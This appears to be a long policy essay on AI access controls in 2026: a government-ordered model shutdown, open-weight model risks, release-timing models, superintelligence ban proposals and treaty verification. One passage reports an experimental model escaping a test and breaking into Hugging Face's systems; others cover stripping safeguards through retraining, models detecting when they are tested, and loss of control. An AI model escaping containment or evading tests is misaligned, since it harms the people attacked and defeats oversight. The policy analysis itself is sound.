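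OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities rather than the whole model. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, classified Astra as OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" cyber level in its safety framework. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The public can still use the model for nearly everything else, and OpenAI can enforce the restriction without knowing users' nationalities. Like Fable's safeguards, however, the restriction depends on classifiers and training that a determined user may get around.

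### What the shutdown cost

The June order was badly targeted by Anderljung and Hazell's measure. A total shutdown stops all legitimate use along with all misuse, so its targetedness ratio is 1, the same as that of a filter that blocks requests at random. The order was probably even less well targeted in practice. If Anthropic's tests were right, anyone who wanted to misuse the Amazon technique could have switched to another model and lost nothing, while people who needed Fable's other abilities had no equal substitute from Anthropic.

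Defenders were among those cut off. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and those outside the United States lost it for longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so defenders lost only their best tool. Compliance was also difficult for businesses, because company software can send requests to a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find out which of their programs used the models and whether any foreign employee could reach those models, even indirectly.

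Allied governments noticed that they had no say. At the G7 summit in June, with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI present, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm both the countries that build on American AI and the companies that sell it. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but the order made no exception for Britain.

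Some writers also blame the order for driving customers to open-weight models, which anyone can download and no government can switch off. The usual evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The order came on 12 June, and nobody knew about it for most of that period. American models were also getting more expensive to use, and a strong free Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out around the same time as the order. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since the service exists to make switching between models easy.

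The National Law Review puts the Chinese share on OpenRouter at about 61% in mid-2026, but without a figure from just before the order to compare it with, this doesn't show an effect either. The remaining evidence is testimony from people such as Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music company, who told reporters that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative. The order probably pushed some customers toward open models, but nobody has shown how many.

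The order may have reduced exposure to attack for eighteen days and led to a better classifier and closer cooperation afterwards. The classifier is an improvement if the Amazon technique was dangerous, but otherwise mostly a nuisance. Anthropic could perhaps have built it without a shutdown, although the threat of one may have sped up the work.

### Who should decide on access

Government officials argued mainly that the danger was large. John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Kessler told Congress that the government had based the order on its own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Lutnick wrote, according to Bove (2026), that his department had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American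 interests, a phrase broad enough to cover nearly anything. Other departments had no formal part in the decision because the rules for is-informed letters do not require their agreement.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law that sets out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. At least 100 executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration with concerns about the restrictions. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies rather than through public rules that apply equally to everyone. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, called the government's moves a power grab that would leave a few people in control of a powerful means of expression.

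The government's history with Anthropic makes the lack of published reasons more troubling. In February 2026, a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and in March a court blocked parts of that action. These events do not prove that the June order was a reprisal. But without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it was a reprisal or a security measure, and a company that fears reprisal may give up more than safety requires.

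Leaving the choice to companies also has drawbacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, which matters a great deal to competing security firms. Reddie, who studies security policy at Berkeley, adds that a company's commercial interests do not always match the public's. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run large projects like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would answer much of the criticism of both the companies and the government. However, it might be too slow if a dangerous jailbreak spread within hours.

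In the meantime, companies still make most of the decisions about access. On 6 October Anthropic announced an expanded verification programme with three levels of access for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest restricted model as of December 2026, which is open only to vetted organisations because of its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. It costs about a third as much per use as Mythos Preview did, so for many organisations the main obstacle is now getting approved. Anthropic decides who qualifies, but the Commerce Department claims the power to overrule it by sending another letter.

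## Open-weight AI models

Anthropic could switch off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because customers used it only through computers that Anthropic managed. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, because it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Since 2025 the strongest of these models have come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Any restriction would have to stop companies in more than one country from releasing weights, which cost almost nothing to copy.

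### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that hosts its own model can monitor customers, close accounts, add filters and withdraw the model. It gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that copies spread quickly after a release, and taking down the original file doesn't remove them. Even the companies that defended open weights in Nvidia's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

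The usual safeguards also stop working. Hosted models often rely on classifiers like Fable 5's, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. The model's own refusals do come with the weights, but the user can change those weights, and the model still has the knowledge it was trained to withhold. Further training can weaken the refusals while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which this took very little data and cost less than a dollar. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, already offers thousands of versions with the safeguards deliberately removed.

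Gomes objects that the same experiments worked on a closed model, because OpenAI let customers retrain it through its servers. He concludes that restricting open weights doesn't fix the real weakness. But a company that sells retraining can inspect the training data and stop offering the service, and nobody can do either when people retrain a downloaded model on their own computers.

Developers could instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before releasing it. Özcan and colleagues want more investment in such methods, but critics have found that the methods either damage useful abilities or are easy to get around.

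### The case for restriction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out the case for restriction in a 2025 paper, which Helen Toner summarises and criticises in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. They argue that advanced models may soon make it much easier to release a new pathogen or disable a power grid, that some people will try, and that one success could kill millions. They therefore propose to track advanced chips, protect weights from theft and build safeguards into models. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would completely defeat the protection against theft and most of the safeguards. In the arithmetic of many holders, it raises *N* to include everyone with a suitable computer and removes the monitoring that kept *p* down.

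Two kinds of misuse, hacking and biological attacks, dominate the debate. Hacking is the more immediate threat. The Astral Codex Ten post *Open Questions On Open Weights* reported in August 2026 that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Biological attacks matter more for risks to humanity as a whole, since a pathogen can spread by itself.

The best evidence on biology is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these, 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group. The AI group did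 better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That range includes both a slight hindrance and more than a doubling. Only nine people finished the core sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect on the outcome that matters most. It is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might get more out of the same advice. Still, it is a useful check on written tests. Early in 2025, OpenAI had said that, according to several of its biology evaluations, its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but a few months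 later novices in a laboratory got at most modest help.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 partly because of its abilities in biology, which shows that the company is worried but not how much the model would help a novice. The best open models of late 2026 are probably more capable in general than the closed models in the trial, so the trial's result offers little reassurance about the open models.

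### The case for openness

Outside researchers can examine and retrain an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Security teams can also use one when a hosted model refuses their requests. In July 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, hosted models' safeguards blocked the work, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*.

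The second argument is about competition. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote in July that nearly half of the founders who answered a survey used open-weight models in their products. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objects that free models discourage investment in frontier ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that free models are little threat if customers still want to pay for frontier ones, and that if customers switch, the frontier models were not worth the extra price. This does not fully answer Ball's objection, because imitators who did not pay for the original research can undercut a company that did. However, people who fear what frontier models will be able to do may not mind if investment in them slows.

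Open weights also give countries some independence. Gomes cites a count that found public cloud centres with the chips AI needs in only 30 countries, with the United States and China holding 49 of the 101 regions that offered them. Most countries cannot train a leading model, but many can run a smaller open one on hardware they already own. The Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* presents open weights as protection against being cut off from abroad, a risk that worried European politicians after the June shutdown. Gomes admits that open weights cannot provide this independence without also letting people remove the safeguards.

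### Marginal risk

Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people should judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. If a would-be attacker could get the same help from a search engine, a library or an older model, the new release adds little risk.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to perform malicious tasks to see what a determined misuser could do with it. OpenAI compared the result with existing models, concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous, and published the weights. Özcan and colleagues object that a standard based on existing models keeps changing, and that no outsider checked how OpenAI applied it. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable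 evaluations.

The moving standard is a serious problem because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If each release makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the previous release did, the chance of success nearly doubles after fourteen releases, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing.

The test therefore suits a single company better than a government. If a rival's equivalent model is already public, a company does little for safety by withholding its own. A government can set rules for many developers, so it should also consider the total risk that all their releases have added since a fixed date.

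### How far behind open models are

Evaluators disagree about how long open models take to match closed ones. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. Two months later Britain's AISI estimated four to eight months. In May 2026 CAISI, part of the American government's NIST, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable overall to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released about six months earlier, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

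Part of the disagreement is about which dates to measure between. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, only about four months apart. The gap also looks shorter if it is measured from a closed model's public release rather than from when the developer first has the model. Anthropic had Mythos Preview by early April but didn't sell any model of that class to the public until June.

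The measured lag also depends on the test. Developers can train their models for public tests, so evaluators who use unpublished questions tend to find a longer lag. Some skills spread faster than others. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a major coding leaderboard. But it was far behind the leading Western models on cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. For someone deciding whether to restrict open weights, the lag in the feared ability matters more than the average lag.

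All these estimates are short compared with the time defenders need, judging by how slowly open-source maintainers fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Toner distinguishes two possible targets for a restriction. A frontier target covers only the most advanced systems of the day, which need ever more chips and money to train. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. Preventing misuse requires a fixed-capability target, and the cost of building a system with that ability falls every year after someone first does it.

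The following example shows how fast this can happen. Let *C* be what a task costs to run on the first model able to do it, and let the price for the same performance fall by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the cost is

*C* ÷ *r*^*t*.

Gomes cites Epoch AI's finding that prices for a given performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, with about 40-fold typical of mid-range tests. Take a search for software flaws that costs $1 million at first:

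| Yearly fall in price | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | $111,000 | $12,300 | $1,370 |
| 40-fold | $25,000 | $625 | $16 |
| 900-fold | $1,110 | $1.23 | under 1 cent |

At the middle rate, a task that only governments and large companies could afford comes within an individual's budget in under two years. A restriction that only raises the price does little to delay this. By the same formula, a tenfold price increase adds log 10 ÷ log *r* years, which is seven and a half months at the 40-fold rate and about a year at the 9-fold rate.

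These are prices for using a trained model. Gomes stresses that the cost of training one has fallen less, so a country that wants to build its own model benefits less from the trend than the table suggests. But a person who downloads open weights does not have to pay for training. Whether the trend will continue is a more important uncertainty. Prices cannot fall 40-fold a year forever, and the price of a dangerous skill may fall faster or slower than the average.

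Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. She concludes that permanent nonproliferation of a fixed AI capability would be invasive and ineffective. She does support delaying wide access for a year or two to lengthen the "adaptation buffer", the time society has to prepare.

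She says her argument does not apply to restrictions at the frontier, such as limiting how many companies can train the largest models. She says it also does not cover the risk that an AI system escapes human control, because people have experience adapting to new weapons but not to machines more capable than they are.

### The "too late" argument

Opponents of restriction argue that these facts together mean a ban would mainly deprive those who obey it, including most defenders. Capable weights are already on countless computers, and no law can remove them. Equivalent models come from several countries, so an American ban would leave the Chinese ones available. Even if every current developer stopped publishing, the cost of reaching the same ability would keep falling until new developers could afford it. Gomes adds that some demand would move to smuggled chips and foreign hosts, where nobody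 monitors use.

This argument is close to decisive for abilities that open models already have. For example, a government in December 2026 cannot keep Kimi K3's coding abilities from criminals.

This argument is much weaker for abilities that no open model has yet. Each release is a separate decision, and copies of Kimi K3 do not contain the next model's skills. Only a few companies are currently both able to train a model near the frontier and willing to give it away, so they are easier to regulate than the millions of people who might download it. The argument then depends on the claim that one of them will always publish. That was a reasonable guess about China in July, when President Xi opened a conference in Shanghai by praising open-source AI. It looked less likely to hold in October, when his government proposed requiring licences to export leading models.

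A restriction on future releases would still probably be temporary, so its value would depend mostly on how defenders used the time.

### Who gets delayed

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models part of this dispute mathematically. The model includes three groups: sophisticated adversaries such as foreign intelligence services, opportunists who use whatever is easy to find, and the many scattered people who defend software and institutions. A laboratory with a dangerous AI model can control access to it, publish it after giving selected defenders a head start, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with minimal safeguards.

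If the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders look for substitutes by stealing it, copying its answers or waiting for a rival's version. Each group finds one at a constant yearly rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If the model gives each user an amount of capability *q*, releasing it immediately adds

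*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to the group's expected capability at that date, compared with withholding it. After one year this is 0.39*q* for adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders. Release gives defenders more because fewer of them would have found another way. Opportunists, however, have almost no substitutes and gain nearly the full *q*.

To rank the policies, Commey adds up benefits and harms over time:

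*W* = ∫ e^(−ρ*t*) [*b*(*t*) − *H*(*t*)] d*t* − *I*.

Here *b* is the benefit of access, including privacy and competition. *H* is the expected harm, which grows as attackers gain on defenders and also includes opportunistic misuse. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight, and *I* is a one-time loss that arises partly because nobody can recall published weights. A simplified version has at most one tipping point, where adversaries find substitutes quickly enough that release becomes better than controlled access. If misuse or the irreversible loss is large enough, there is no tipping point and controlled access is always better.

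With Commey's baseline numbers, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then publish with safeguards, though publishing with safeguards immediately is nearly as good. He warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. In the model, safeguards help because they deter some opportunists, even though experts can remove them.

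He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start in 31%, permanent control in 18% and release with minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares are not the probabilities that each policy is best. Permanent control was best in 32% of cases when he let the assumptions vary more widely, and in 8% when he narrowed their range.

The most practical result concerns the head start, which works only if defenders finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the laboratory publishes. If repairs happen at a yearly rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

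μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With the baseline μ of 2.5, or about five months for an average repair, a three-month head start succeeds 42% of the time and no head start can do better than 72%. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, even a full year succeeds only 11% of the time.

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That fits theft, but not the most obvious route in 2026, a foreign company releasing a similar model to everyone at once. Such a release would shorten the delay for both groups without favouring adversaries, so withholding would be less useful than he assumes but also less unfair to defenders. He also takes how harmful a catastrophe would be as an input, so readers cannot use his model to decide whether a small risk of extinction outweighs the benefits of openness, though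 they can use it to see which numbers they would need.

### American and Chinese policy in 2026

American export law has mostly not restricted open-weight models. A January 2025 rule required licences to export the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but it did not control open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The government withdrew the rule in May 2025.

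Pressure for restrictions grew in July 2026 after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of illegally acquiring Nvidia chips and of training its model on answers from American models. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to a general ban. Nvidia, Microsoft and others then published their open letter against prohibition, and the number of signatories grew to nearly 150. Many had something to gain, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models. OpenAI also signed, though the Times reported that both it and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models. Anthropic did not sign. It said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities, but that doesn't settle what should happen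 to models that have them.

On 4 August the White House told American companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei had asked for compulsory tests of both open and closed models. Like the letter, an article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but it argues that this is no reason to exempt them from requirements to reduce risk. That seems right, because testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, since the developer cannot fix problems in copies people have already downloaded. The government can still test Chinese models once they are public, as CAISI does, but by then it can only warn people.

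In October the government made public a Department of Homeland Security order excluding DeepSeek's models from federal civilian systems. On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees proposed excluding all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contracts, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models with Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, and which then cost billions to remove. The committee concedes that the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the committees want a national programme to build one.

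These measures may protect American data and reduce dependence on a rival, but they do little to prevent catastrophic misuse. A terrorist could use a model without a federal contract, and a capable American open model would be as easy to misuse as a Chinese one. The committees object to where the models come from, not to their openness. Even so, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged Congress in early December to preserve access to open-weight models.

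China's government moved closer to restricting open weights themselves. On 16 October it published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export it would control. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, which no released Chinese model was then thought to have reached;
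- it has at least two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models had;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including overall performance, safety and volume of use.

The draft exempts anything already public, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rule becomes final. Until then, exporters have to register covered transfers in advance. It is not fully clear that posting weights online counts as an export, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover such posting. ChinaTalk reads most of the draft as protecting intellectual property and state security. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop the flow of models but is not stopping it now. Whatever Beijing's motive, both governments have now claimed the power to decide who may use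 their companies' best models.

### What a ban would have to prohibit

A ban could apply to the people who publish weights, the websites and cloud companies that host them, or everyone who runs them. Enforcement gets harder and more intrusive with each of these groups. A government can easily watch the handful of companies that train leading models. It could also order large hosts to remove a model's weights, which would inconvenience casual users but not those who already have copies or can find them abroad. To stop people running a model at home, it would have to search private computers, much as the authorities in Bostrom's easy-nukes story search for batteries.

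A ban would also have to define what it covers. The Atlantic Council asks what would happen to an American company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, an American start-up that improves one, or an altered version hosted in Europe. A ban that allows altered versions would be easy to avoid, but one that includes them could cover products whose makers barely know which model they started from.

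Export controls are a poor tool for the later steps. The regulations do not apply to software that someone has made public without restricting its further distribution (CustomsMobile, *§ 734.7*). The Commerce Department could try to rewrite that exemption, but it would then need developers to identify everyone who downloads a model. Just Security points out that such checks would destroy the open access that defines these models and do little about misuse inside the United States.

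Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they apply before a model's weights are published. A government can restrict the chips needed for training, require developers to protect unpublished weights from theft, and limit the bulk copying of a hosted model's answers. These measures slow the arrival of the next open model but don't affect those already released.

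The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain instead of a ban. American companies would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and copying. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. This resembles Commey's head start, and the evaluation would come before release, while it can still prevent one. The requirement would not bind Chinese developers, though a good American alternative might take some of their users.

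### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. The encryption cases of the 1990s suggested that source code is protected because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks weights are different because they mainly work as instructions for a machine. Nobody can learn what a model's author thinks by reading billions of numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly predicts that courts will protect the algorithms behind a model but probably not its weights.

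Another essay in Lawfare answers that language models have a clear claim to count as pure speech because they are made from human expression and model it. The government would then need a compelling reason for any restriction and would have to draft it narrowly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, arguing that most of a model's answers should not count as one person communicating with another, but that some laws on weights could still be unconstitutional.

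Rozenshtein has the better argument about what weights are for, since nearly everyone who downloads them wants to run them. But the dissenting judge in Bernstein's case made the same argument about encryption code and was outvoted. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study them, which is closer to ordinary scientific communication.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn ruling in Bernstein's case suggests three: precise grounds for refusing a licence, a deadline for every decision, and a right of appeal to a court. A law on open weights could include all three with little loss of safety, if Congress could specify in advance which capabilities are too dangerous to publish.

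## Proposals to ban superintelligence

The dispute over open weights is about how widely to share dangerous AI models. Some writers think nobody should build superintelligence at all, or that only an authorised international body should, and only once someone knows how to do so safely.

### Why one holder would be too many

Limiting a technology to a few careful holders helps if their care keeps *p*, each holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, very low. But if nobody can control the technology, *p* is high for everyone. If *p* is 50%, ten holders would almost certainly cause a catastrophe within a year, and even a single holder would have a 50% chance of causing one.

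The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, thinks superintelligence would be uncontrollable. AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help them control the next. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares this plan to a fern relying on a first-grader who looks after it because she likes its fronds. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover may seem to work, but General Motors will serve the fern's needs only if its bosses and shareholders happen to care about ferns.

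In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more worried about how someone would build superintelligence. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year. They think anyone who started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can rehearse the later stages without risking disaster.

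Neither argument is a proof. Aguirre admits the formal results on uncontrollability are less thorough than those in pure mathematics, and he hopes that a very different kind of AI might have provable safety properties. But the case for a ban does not require certainty. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments racing to build superintelligence would tolerate a risk above 10%.

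### Four proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement does not say who would enforce the prohibition or how, which probably helped such different people agree on it.

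Aguirre proposes that no AI system be allowed to use more than 10^27 operations in total or run faster than 10^20 operations per second, which he equates to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. When he wrote, in March 2025, no system had used 10^27 operations in training. Developers would have to report anything above a hundredth of either limit. For AI short of superintelligence, he relies mainly on liability. Companies would be strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and some executives could face criminal charges. Systems that lack one of those qualities would be treated more leniently.

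The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would cap training at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit and well below the roughly 2 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. People could keep using existing models but could not train better ones. The treaty would also restrict research.

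Hendrycks and colleagues reject a moratorium. They propose that the great powers deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence before scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
| Aguirre | Using more than 10^27 operations, or running a system above 10^20 per second | National governments under an international agreement, helped by locks built into chips |
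| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 operations, and research that advances frontier AI | A coalition led by the United States and China, with its own inspectors |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nothing by law, but rivals would not tolerate a bid for dominance | Each great power, through the threat of sabotage |

Another option is to have one international institution do all frontier AI development, much as the Baruch Plan proposed for atomic energy. Aguirre endorses one such proposal, *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own.

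### A treaty step by step

MIRI's draft is the most detailed of these plans. It would work roughly like this:

1. **Register the chips.** Governments find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site that inspectors can monitor. Chip makers account for new production.
2. **Cap training.** Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 is legal, but inspectors watch it.
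3. **Inspect.** A technical body checks that registered chips do only permitted work, such as answering questions with existing models.
4. **Restrict research.** Members outlaw research that would make frontier AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Ways of training a model across many scattered computers might be an example.
5. **Respond to violations.** Governments start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort they may hack, seize or destroy the hardware, even in a country that never signed.

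A cluster small enough to escape registration could not exceed the cap quickly. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

Step 4 exists because better algorithms and data can also improve AI, even without more chips. It would affect more people than any other step because it would make some kinds of computer science illegal.

### What inspectors could check

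Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which makes them easier for inspectors to detect than forbidden research, which can be done in one room. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to detect or prevent such research. Aaron Scher works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, but he remains unsure how easy verification would be.

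A ban would be easier to monitor at known AI companies than at secret projects. Inspectors could work inside the companies full time, as American nuclear regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI programs could screen a company's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, which would protect trade secrets. Someone would still have to check that the company submitted the right code and that nobody had tricked the screening program.

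Reviewing large training runs for unfamiliar methods is a particularly useful check. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm using a few hidden chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The review would therefore make the discovery much less valuable, even though it would not find the laboratory.

Testing finished models is less reliable. A sudden improvement would suggest that somebody had broken the rules, but no known test can establish the limit of what a model can do, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

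Scher's proposal relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. He cites an American programme that gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to informants and their families. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Inspectors could also demand access to suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its members that right, but none has used it.

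Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. His colleague Peter Barnett studied the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half of the innovations had required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers in a hidden laboratory would often not know whether they had found anything useful.

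That difficulty gets worse as AI takes over the research. A secret project run by people needs dozens of experts, any of whom might reveal it, while one run by AI needs only chips and a capable model. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. He suggests, among other measures, preventing the development of models that can do this research, for instance by limiting code to 5% of their training data. It may already be too late to do this for some abilities, since the weights of strong programming models such as Kimi K3 are public.

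### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, as do Hendrycks and colleagues, because chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the uranium industry. Only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes the vast majority of AI chips, and a few firms such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design them. Aguirre therefore thinks governments could verify a cap with help from a handful of companies.

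Engineers can also build controls into chips, an advantage over uranium. A chip can carry a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages. If a monitoring station sends a message and gets a signed reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the station, because no signal travels faster than light. Engineers could also design chips to connect only to approved chips, or to stop working unless someone regularly renews their licence. Hendrycks and colleagues think firmware updates could add some of these features to existing chips.

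Aguirre says similar locks on phones have generally proved secure. But a government that owns thousands of chips has more time, money and expertise to break a lock than a phone thief does. Scher notes that digital rights management, a comparable attempt to control what people do with films and software, has a poor record.

A more basic difference, which Toner's comparison with uranium brings out, is that the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps shrinking. AI models are also easier to copy than bombs, since a country that steals a model's weights can run as many copies as its chips allow.

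Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres. This is plausible for a site that uses as much power as a city, but not for eight chips in an office. Treaty inspectors could therefore monitor large-scale training much as nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment plants, but they could not monitor small-scale research that way.

### What happened to American chip controls

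The American controls on AI chip exports to China are the best available evidence on whether governments can keep track of chips, though they were never meant to stop superintelligence.

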